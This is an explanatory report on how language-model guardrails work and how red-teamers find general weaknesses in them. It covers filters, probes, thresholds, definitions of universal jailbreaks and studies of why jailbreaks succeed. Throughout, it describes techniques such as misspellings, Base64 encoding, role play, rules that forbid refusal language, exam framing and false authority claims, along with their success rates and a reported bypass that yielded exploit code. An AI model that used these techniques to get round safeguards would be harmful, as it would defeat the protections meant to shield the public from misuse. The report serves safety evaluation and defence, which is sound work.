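# Finding general weaknesses in language-model guardrails by hand: misspellings, lists and long prompts

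## How language models are guarded and how people test the guards

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model that can explain how a virus infects a cell, or find a flaw in a piece of software, can also do so for someone who means harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, or guardrails, to prevent harmful answers to harmful requests. Testers inside and outside the companies then try to get past the guardrails to find their weaknesses. Many testers are more interested in features of a prompt that weaken a guardrail across many requests, such as misspelled words, a request for a list or sheer length, than in single prompts that happen to work.

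### The path from prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. Software first splits it into tokens, short strings of characters that the model handles as units. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelled word is often split into several. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms these numbers through dozens of layers. The intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the output of the last layer to pick the next token of the answer, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

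Some developers use an input filter, which examines the prompt before the model answers. Anthropic built one for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, the filter screened every prompt, and a flagged prompt got either a refusal or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Outside testers could not easily tell which model had answered. Anthropic also runs automated checks on every request to the newer Fable 5.2.

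A prompt that passes the input filter reaches the model, which may refuse to answer. An output filter can then check the answer, often while the model is still producing it. Separate input and output filters can miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built at Anthropic to catch such answers by checking them together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the combined filter. The second rate is about half the first, but it is uncertain because it is based on only two vulnerabilities.

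OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, describes trained refusals as one layer among several. In two of the models, classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes, here safe and unsafe) monitor the activations while the answer forms. If they detect a dangerous pattern, the system pauses the text sent to the user until a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. In all three models, a fast filter also sends conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that compares the answer with OpenAI's policy and can block it. Accounts that repeatedly trigger these systems may lose access.

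### Refusals, guard models and probes

The refusals come from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey by Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), explains that developers show the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a second model, fitted to people's preferences between answers, supplies the reward. A trained model can still answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. On OpenAI's biology tests, the largest GPT-5.6 model responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, and needlessly refused 1.1% of benign prompts, down from 8.3%.

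Models refuse less often when prompts are written to get around their refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on a set of cybersecurity prompts written for this purpose, the same GPT-5.6 model refused 59% and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. Astra therefore still failed to refuse roughly one request in twelve. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind adds filters around the model because safety training has limits.

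One kind of filter is a guard model, a separate language model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Guard models tend to be small. Those that *TRACE* (2026) lists, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while a large commercial model can have hundreds of billions. Developers keep guard models small mostly to save money and time, since a filter has to process every request, the vast majority of them harmless, and the user waits while it runs. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking all traffic with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost of the service.

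A filter can also be small because its task is narrow. OpenAI released a guard model that reasons from a written policy, but OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that this model can be slow and costly to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform it. But large general-purpose models cope better with inputs unlike those in the training data, as Kramár and colleagues note, so a small filter may misread a prompt in an unusual form that the model behind it can still interpret correctly.

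A probe needs even less computation, because it uses activations that the protected model has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the difference for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter needs about 8 billion. In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

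A guard that takes little compute can still be accurate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model built by Reflection AI. They compared it with Kimi K3, a full language model that read the text of the same conversations, and set both to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe had this advantage on long sessions in which a model uses tools, the kind of material it was trained on. General-purpose models did better on short, isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare.

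Developers often combine the two kinds of filter. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic, a probe screened every conversation and passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a guard model that uses more computation. The combination used roughly a fortieth as much computation as their earlier single filter.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Guard models and probes typically produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system acts. Two rates describe the result:

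- The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags. Many papers call it recall, and the remainder is the miss rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags.

Lowering the threshold makes a probe flag more harmful requests but also more benign ones. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 benign ones. At a strict setting, it flagged 67.6% of the harmful requests (676) and 2.00% of the benign ones (15). At a looser setting, it flagged 78.7% (787) and 5.73% (43), so it caught 111 more harmful requests and raised 28 more false alarms.

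More than half of the test set was harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic, so those numbers make the looser setting look better than it would be in use. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the filter wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest. It will then raise about fifty false alarms for every harmful request. This is why developers who serve the public set strict limits on false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their filters to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

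*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two other rules for setting the threshold. One maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, which catches every known example but can miss a new harmful prompt with a lower score, the kind testers look for.

Anthropic has at times deliberately accepted many false alarms. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the filter blocks anyway, so that a prompt that gets slightly past the filter's boundary is still harmless. At launch, this margin covered nearly all of biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Retraining can reduce one kind of error without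 increasing the other, which moving the filter's threshold cannot do.

Published guard models differ widely in how many harmless items they flag and how many harmful ones they miss. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that, averaged over several benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones, while WildGuard flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma flagged the fewest harmless items of the three, 3.8%, but missed half of the harmful ones. A guard model's score is also not a dependable probability. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the cases in which a guard model is wrong with more than 90% confidence, and some of the best classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, did comparatively badly on this measure.

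### Testing, judging and the missing baseline

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. People may write the prompts themselves or use a program to generate them. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. What a successful jailbreak shows depends on which safeguards were in place. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluation on the model alone, without the filters that surround it in the product. A success there shows that the model's own safeguards failed, but the filters might still have blocked the answer from reaching a customer.

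A test also needs a judge, which is the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. The crudest automatic judge is a list of keywords, which fails whenever an answer expresses the same thing in other words. Language models are the popular choice, though Purpura and colleagues warn that they can judge specialised subjects poorly. Human reviewers notice more of what an answer implies, but they are slow and often disagree about what counts as a success.

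The judge's standard can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate, because a jailbroken model may give an answer that sounds harmful but is useless. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% when the questions were disguised in the ways that two jailbreaks require. In their red teaming, they therefore counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many points on a grading rubric as the answer of a model without safeguards. A judge who counted every answer that wasn't a refusal would report many more successes from the same transcripts.

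Testers usually report the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. This rate alone is little help in judging an attack, because guardrails also fail on undisguised harmful requests. The baseline is the failure rate on the same requests asked plainly. Kramár and colleagues provide figures for this comparison. They ran several filters on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests before and after applying a list of known jailbreaks to them.

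| Filter | Missed, asked plainly | Missed, with known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.69% | 70.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a filter | 8.58% | 8.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a filter | 16.01% | 10.64% |
| The researchers' selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% |

The jailbreaks worked very well against the simple probe. About one in eleven jailbroken prompts got past Gemini 2.5 Flash, but plain prompts got past it nearly as often, so a tester who ran only the jailbroken prompts could have overestimated the jailbreaks' effect. The selected probe caught more of the jailbroken prompts than of the plain ones, perhaps because their odd wording made them easier to detect. The model behind a filter might still have refused the prompts that the filter missed.

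OpenAI tested its strongest automatically discovered jailbreak on a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened them.

Numbers of this kind require many requests, and a tester often starts with a single failure. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic then repeated the demonstration on other models and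 found that every one it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison supports it. The original answers alone could not have done so, because they were equally compatible with a failure tied to one prompt and with a weakness that would recur across thousands of others.

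## What counts as a general weakness and what counts as a one-off failure

A general weakness is a feature of inputs that raises a guardrail's failure rate across many requests, wordings and repeated tries. A one-off failure depends on one exact prompt, one request or one lucky sample. To tell them apart, a tester who gets one harmful answer must try the same feature with other requests and the original request without the feature.

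### A nameable feature that raises the failure rate

The tester must be able to describe the feature well enough that someone who reads only the description can write new inputs that have it. For example, a reader could work from "contains several misspelled words" but not from "resembles the prompt that worked earlier", because they haven't seen that prompt.

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, applied this standard to CLIP, a program that turns text into lists of numbers for image generators. They collected pairs of sentences that differ in meaning but get nearly the same numbers from CLIP. A language model described what the pairs had in common, for example that CLIP ignores words like "few" and "many", and then wrote 82 new pairs from each description. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, at least half of the new pairs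 also failed, and for 7, at least three-quarters did. For the same types of failure, pairs written from GPT-4's descriptions failed 80.2% of the time and pairs written from GPT-3.5's failed 69.5% of the time, so a vague description can make a real weakness look smaller than it is.

The feature must also raise the failure rate. Its effect on a request is the probability that the guardrail fails with the feature added, minus the probability that it fails when the request is asked plainly. The feature is a general weakness if its effect is positive on average over the requests that matter, and not only because of a handful of them. Testers estimate the effect with a paired test, sending the same request with and without the feature.

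In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) use two measures to decide whether a pattern of ordinary errors is worth teaching to users. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. If a model makes 40 errors on a test, and gets 20 fraction questions wrong and 40 right, then fractions have a coverage of 50% and an error ratio of 0.5.

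Stringham and colleagues used an error rate of 0.5 as their cutoff, though they note that even one wrong answer in four may deserve a warning in medicine. On a set of mathematics questions, GPT-3.5's error rate was above the cutoff in every subject, so each subject counted as a failure pattern, although it would be simpler to say that the model was bad at mathematics. A paired test avoids this problem because it compares each request with itself.

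How common a feature is in normal traffic matters less for guardrails than for ordinary errors. Someone who wants a harmful answer can add misspellings to any request, so a failure triggered by a rare feature can still be a serious weakness.

### How far a weakness extends

A weakness can be general across repeated samples, requests, variants of the feature, models, and successive versions of one model. It can be general in one of these ways and narrow in another.

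Repeated samples matter because a model usually picks each token partly at random, so a single success is weak evidence even about the prompt that produced it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or full answer) on different tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, a single answer matched the verdict from all 20 tries 92.5% of the time. The judge that assigned the verdicts caused some of the variation. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the verdicts for Qwen 2.5 still changed on 81 requests, and at least 9 of those changes came from the judge alone.

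Guardrails are much stronger on some topics than on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A technique that works on the easier topics may fail on biology.

Trying variants of a prompt shows whether the tester has correctly identified the feature that weakens the guardrail. If misspelling in general weakens it, both dropping and swapping letters should work. If only one misspelling of one word works, the cause may be how the software splits that word into tokens. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of commercial models by the testing organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted most of their jailbreaks from public ones instead of copying them, because they expected developers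 to have blocked the exact wordings in circulation but not the mechanisms behind them.

Variants can also inflate a count of weaknesses. Timm and colleagues correct for this by measuring the overlap between each pair of jailbreaks. Overlap is the number of components the two share divided by the total number of distinct components across the two. If n equally successful jailbreaks have an average overlap of ρ, they count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) distinct ones. Ten jailbreaks therefore count as ten if they share no components, about 1.8 if their average overlap is 0.5, and one if they are identical.

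The same researchers found that some techniques raised the success rate on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 across the topics tested, while others helped only on some combinations of model and topic. Results also differed between versions of Grok. The number of an expert's jailbreaks that worked on most biology requests fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. A finding about "Grok" that didn't specify the version and topic would therefore have been wrong for one of the two versions.

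### Universal jailbreaks and transferable attacks

A universal jailbreak works on most or all of a set of harmful requests, whereas a general weakness only has to make failure more likely. A feature that raised the failure rate from 5% to 15% on every topic would be a general weakness but not a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak also often combines several techniques, so its success does not show which of them mattered. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculate each technique's lift, which is the success rate of the combinations that include it minus the success rate of those that do not. Lift is much closer to a measure of general weakness than the count of universal jailbreaks is.

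A transferable attack works on models other than the one it was developed on. Some are character strings found by computer search, and these can transfer even though nobody can name the feature responsible. With a general weakness, people can name the feature, but the weakness may exist in only one model.

A gap in topic coverage is a different fault. If safety training never covered a subject, the model answers harmful questions about it however the user words them. A tester who tries only misspelled questions on that subject will see a high failure rate and may blame the spelling.

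### Same meaning, different form

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, treat many jailbreaks as one kind of fault, in which a model responds safely to one input but not to another with the same meaning. The second input might be a translation of an English request, or the same request spread over several messages. In the strong version of their goal, a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to every input that means the same.

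Current models are far from that goal, so the researchers also define a weaker one, limited to failures that meet four conditions:

- The safe and the unsafe case have the same meaning.
- People can explain the difference between them simply, for instance as a change of language.
- The failure occurs on more than one model.
- The failure occurs across a significant number of harmful goals, without adjustment for each.

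The formal definition uses a link M that pairs each input in one set with exactly one input in another. Two paired inputs count as equivalent if they are equally harmful and mean the same. A tester can show that they mean the same by using a numerical measure of similarity or a clearly specified change that reasonably preserves meaning. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to either input guarantees a safe response to its partner.

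This definition covers only consistency. A system that answered every harmful request would satisfy it, because it would have no safe response to carry over. The framework therefore doesn't address gaps in topic coverage, and a tester still needs to know the failure rate on plain requests. It also leaves out jailbreaks that change what the user is asking for.

The features this report covers don't all fit the framework equally well. Misspelling a request normally keeps its meaning. Asking for a list changes the form of the answer, and a long prompt contains extra material that may change the meaning.

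Comparing results pair by pair can reveal differences that are lost in averages. Broomfield and colleagues sent the same harmful content in one message and in several. The average success rates across all models were close, at 21.0% and 24.1% respectively. But on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages, and 8.3% worked only in a single message. Random variation between samples probably explains some of these mismatches, but it would not by itself produce a five-to-one difference.

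The framework also suggests a defence, in which the system rewrites an unusual input as plain English with the same meaning and checks whether the model refuses that version. On a set of image-based attacks, this reduced the success rate against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. This defence would not help with topics the guardrails don't cover, because the model would answer the plain version too.

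### Where testers draw the line

Organisations that test for universal jailbreaks need a numerical rule, and their rules differ. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target requests in a domain, but the protocol for their tests at Anthropic is stricter. OpenAI pays outside testers for universal jailbreaks under the rules in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

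| Tester | Requests | Bar for "universal" |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Eight, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | All eight answers reach at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model |
| Timm and colleagues | 72 in each of five domains | Success on at least 75% of requests in at least one domain |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | One prompt gets answers to all ten from a new chat |
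| OpenAI, 2026 | Five, on biology | One prompt gets answers to all five from a new chat |

These rules can classify the same technique differently. Suppose a technique has a 75% chance of success on each request, independently of the others. In a single pass, it would succeed on all eight of Anthropic's questions only 10% of the time, but it would meet FAR.AI's threshold slightly more than half the time. Anthropic's protocol partly allows for this with a second category, "high-risk vulnerability", which requires more than five successes out of eight. Both categories still miss a technique that yields 40% of an unguarded model's detail on every question, and one that works only on subjects outside the eight questions, such as fraud.

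FAR.AI's rule would miss a moderate weakness that appears in every domain. Each technique must first succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, then on 12 of 24, and finally on 54 of 72 (75%). A feature that raised the failure rate from almost zero to 30% in all five domains would usually fail at the first stage and would almost never pass the last. Yet a technique that works in only one domain counts as universal. The automatic judge also missed 23.6% of the answers that human reviewers counted as successes, so a technique with a true success rate above 75% can measure below it.

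OpenAI's rules exclude a weakness that needs different wording for each question, even if the same feature causes every success. In 2025 the company offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions and $10,000 for a set of prompts that together did the same. It later raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

AISI uses a looser definition, calling a jailbreak universal if it overrides safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories". Unlike FAR.AI's rule, this definition requires a jailbreak to work across different subjects, but it doesn't set a success rate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined.

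None of these rules measures how much harm a jailbreak could do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that a narrow jailbreak is still dangerous if it works in a high-risk field. They also complain that developers grade severity by unpublished standards, so one company may give its top rating to a flaw that another treats as minor.

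### When the topic matters more than the wording

A study of a medical model shows how easily a tester can confuse a weakness to the form of a prompt with a gap in the topics the guardrails cover. MedGemma-4B is a small open model from Google whose documentation prohibits certain uses, such as recommending an exact dose or giving a definitive diagnosis. In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) wrote 50 questions for each of five prohibited uses, phrased every question in six ways, and ran each version three times, producing 4,500 answers.

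The failure rate ranged from 4.7% to 83.2% depending on the topic, but only from 29.0% to 53.1% depending on how the question was asked. Commanding the model to answer had little effect, and repeating the question three times added 8.3 percentage points. Presenting the question as part of a medical exam and claiming that a doctor had already given some unsafe advice had larger effects.

| Topic | Asked plainly | As an exam question | With a doctor's supposed advice |
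|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping emergency care | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.3% |
| Treatment | 5.3% | 18.0% | 47.3% |
| Dosage | 17.3% | 71.3% | 36.0% |
| Diagnosis | 32.9% | 84.0% | 59.3% |
| Drug interactions | 87.3% | 91.3% | 50.7% |

On drug interactions, the failure rate was 91.3% for questions in exam form and 87.3% for plain questions, so the exam form added only four points and almost all of the failures were due to the topic. A tester who tried only the exam form on this topic might report a powerful jailbreak. On dosage and diagnosis, the exam form added more than 50 points, which is a real weakness to that framing. It holds across questions within those two topics but is absent for emergency care.

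The two strongest changes both alter more than the question's form. The exam version gives the question a new purpose, and the doctor version adds a false claim, so Broomfield and colleagues' framework would probably exclude at least the doctor version. Repetition doesn't change the meaning, and its effect was much smaller.

Buskila's way of counting failures probably exaggerates the gap between topics. Any definite verdict on a drug combination counted as a failure, even a correct warning that two drugs are dangerous together. For the doctor version, the judge was told to count an answer as a failure only if the model endorsed the unsafe advice or gave it as its own. That difference may explain part of the fall from 87.3% to 50.7%, which Buskila attributes to the model's readiness to disagree when asked for its opinion.

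Buskila's three automatic judges gave the same label to only 36.1% of the answers, and the failure rates they measured for plain questions were 29.0%, 12.9% and 6.0%. All three ranked the exam version first or second among the six ways of asking. One judge ranked the doctor version highest and another ranked it lowest, but the judge that ranked it lowest worked by matching text patterns and was unreliable for that version. The study covers one small model and questions built from templates, so its exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

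### Three hard cases

Suppose a misspelled request gets a harmful answer once in fifty tries, and the plain request never does in another fifty. The true failure rate could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 10% for the misspelled version, and as high as about 6% for the plain one, so these results give no good reason to think the misspelling had any effect. If thousands of tries on many topics confirmed a rate of 2% for misspelled requests and almost zero for plain ones, misspelling would be a general weakness despite the low rate. At a 2% rate, someone who could make fifty independent tries would have a 64% chance of at least one success, unless the developer closed the account first.

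Another phrasing might work on every topic but on only one model. Broomfield and colleagues would not count it, because they require a failure to occur on several models, while FAR.AI would count it if it met the 75% bar. Under the definition used here, it is a general weakness of that model. The cause is probably how the developer trained or filtered the model, so other developers have less to learn from it, but the model's users face the same risk whether or not other models share the weakness.

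The third case is an input that gets past a filter but reaches a model that cannot understand it. Broomfield and colleagues observed this failure to understand when they put instructions in Welsh and Tamil into images. The models understood 2.83% of these, compared with 44.82% of instructions in those languages sent as text. Attacks in such images succeeded 8.58% of the time, compared with 22.35% for the English equivalents, but the lower figure is poor evidence of safety because the judge scored both refusals and failures to read the request as zero. A filter that consistently lets such inputs through has a general weakness, even if the system as a whole produces no harmful answers. The system would have that weakness too if its developer put a model that could read the images behind the same filter.

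## Why testers look for general weaknesses: the argument and its objections

A tester with a week to spend could collect a hundred prompts that get harmful answers, or could take a few such prompts and work out what they have in common. The case for looking for common features rests on four premises:

- There are too many possible prompts for anyone to check or patch one by one.
- Many failures share a cause.
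- A repair aimed at the cause also covers prompts that nobody has tried.
- A general weakness does more harm than a one-off failure, because people without skill can reuse it.

The claim about numbers is close to certain. The other three hold only in part.

### Too many prompts to patch one by one

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tried about thirty ways of presenting 32 harmful requests, taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Most simple changes to a prompt worked on only a minority of the requests, but combinations did better. Against GPT-4, three changes succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of the requests when used alone, and on 56% when used together. Ten changes that people can freely combine give 1,023 combinations, even if the wording and the request stay the same.

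Training a model to refuse one kind of prompt can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak failed against it. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method worked. Today's models refuse far more than those of 2023, but the number of combinations has not shrunk.

Patching single prompts still has some value, because many people copy jailbreaks instead of inventing them. One prompt from a public jailbreak-sharing site worked against GPT-4 on 75% of the requests. Blocking it would have stopped everyone who could only paste it, though developers would have needed a new patch to stop people who could alter it.

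### Two proposed causes

Safety training is added to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text, and instruction training, which teaches it to do what the user asks. Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks exploit two faults in how the three interact, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise when a prompt makes refusal conflict with something else the model learned to do. For example, a prompt can pair a harmful request with a harmless-looking instruction about the answer's style or opening that an ordinary refusal would break. The model must then either disobey the instruction or answer the request. Once an answer has started cooperatively, pretraining also favours continuing it, because ordinary text rarely reverses itself after a few words.

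Wei and colleagues tested this explanation with controls. Telling GPT-4 how to begin its answer worked on 7 of the 32 requests. Telling it to begin with a neutral greeting instead worked on 2, and 1 request worked with no added instruction. An instruction that ruled out the usual language of refusal worked on 8 requests, and the opposite instruction worked on none. The gap between 7 and 2 could be partly chance, but the gap between 8 and 0 is hard to explain that way.

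They traced the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, the formula rewards answers that people prefer, penalises drifting away from the pretrained model, and rewards doing well on pretraining text. Safety training of this kind therefore always involves a trade-off between refusals and the behaviour learned in pretraining, and a larger model or more data does not remove it.

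Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand kinds of input that it never learned to refuse. This can happen because pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training does. The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, an encoding that computers use to write data as ordinary letters and digits. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to it than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could understand the encoding better. When requests were put into a Base64 version, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, and 91% of its answers were unclear because it mostly couldn't read the encoding.

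Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Small guard models may likewise miss harmful requests that the model they protect can understand.

The two causes can produce the same failure. Misspellings probably get past guardrails because of mismatched generalisation, if safety training contains mostly well-spelled requests. A request for a list could succeed through either cause, because lists may be rare in the safety data or the instruction to produce one may conflict with refusing. More varied safety data would help if lists are rare in the data, but might do little if the conflict is the cause.

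### What later research kept and changed

Researchers still use these two causes to explain jailbreaks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis, which it aims to refine, and *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) lists competing objectives among the things that jailbreaks exploit. But Wei and colleagues could observe only the answers of closed models, while later researchers studied the internal workings of open ones.

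In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched two small models for a literal competition between continuing text and refusing. They studied one kind of jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text, and switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The jailbreak succeeded more often when they switched off some heads, which they called safety heads, and less often when they switched off others, which they called continuation heads.

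They then strengthened the heads instead. On one set of harmful requests, the jailbreak normally succeeded against Llama 2 7B 16.0% of the time. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. This is good evidence that the two tendencies compete, at least for one kind of jailbreak in models far smaller than the commercial ones.

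Other work has split refusal itself into two steps. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured whether a model recognises a request as harmful separately from whether it is about to refuse. They averaged the activations for 300 harmful prompts, subtracted the average for 300 harmless ones, and scaled the difference to length one:

v = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / length of that difference

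The result is a direction in the space of activations, and a new prompt gives a strong signal if its activations point the same way. Activations at the last token of the user's request gave a direction for harmfulness, and those just after the request, before the model starts its answer, gave a separate direction for refusal.

In Llama 3.1 8B, three kinds of successful jailbreak produced different patterns in the model's harmfulness and refusal signals. When the prompt gave the model a persona to play, the harmfulness signal stayed on but the refusal signal was weak. When the prompt disguised the request as computer code, both signals were weak. When another language model had reworded the request, the harmfulness signal was weak but the refusal signal was on, and the model answered anyway.

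The persona pattern looks like competing objectives, since the model detects the harm and still complies. The code pattern looks like mismatched generalisation. The reworded requests don't fit neatly under either cause. An expert who inspected a model with *NeuroBreak* (2025) similarly found that several families of jailbreak used a shared internal pathway, while rewritten instructions used a different one. So failures share causes, but there are probably more than two, and some jailbreaks have little in common with the rest.

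A shared cause can also be too broad to guide a repair. Wei and colleagues explain several attacks by competing objectives. Claude v1.3 resisted two of them, role play and the instruction about how to begin, but it still failed on 16% of requests when the prompt ruled out the language of refusal and on 25% when the prompt restricted the style of the answer. Anthropic's repairs therefore hadn't fixed competing objectives as a whole.

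### Whether a repair covers prompts nobody has tried

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well a repair based on a few examples generalizes. They showed the defender one successful prompt from each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 more prompts for each strategy, in the style of the example but aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers retrained an input filter on these prompts and harmless conversations. They tested it on new prompts that used the same strategies and on altered versions of the strategies, some with a different cipher or added misspellings.

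Averaged over three protected models, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the original strategies and more than 15 for the altered ones. Most of this benefit depended on the variety of the training prompts. When the researchers trained the filter only on the six observed examples, repeated many times, the average success rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated prompts.

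Peng and colleagues also tried a cruder defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns that block any matching prompt. It did well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones than the retrained filter did. The retrained filter had evidently learned something broader than wording, though nobody had diagnosed why the jailbreaks worked. The researchers chose the altered versions themselves, so an attacker who set out to defeat the new filter might have done better.

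A filter can perform badly when its training doesn't generalize in this way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, most of which placed a harmful request in a plausible business or research setting. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the best result of the ten, but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points between the two sets.

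The difference between these two figures may not be due to novelty alone, because the public set included 500 harmless prompts and the new set only 10. A guard model that lets nearly everything through will therefore score well on the public set and badly on the new one, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's totals are detailed enough to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone.

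| Guard model | All public prompts correct | All new prompts correct | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

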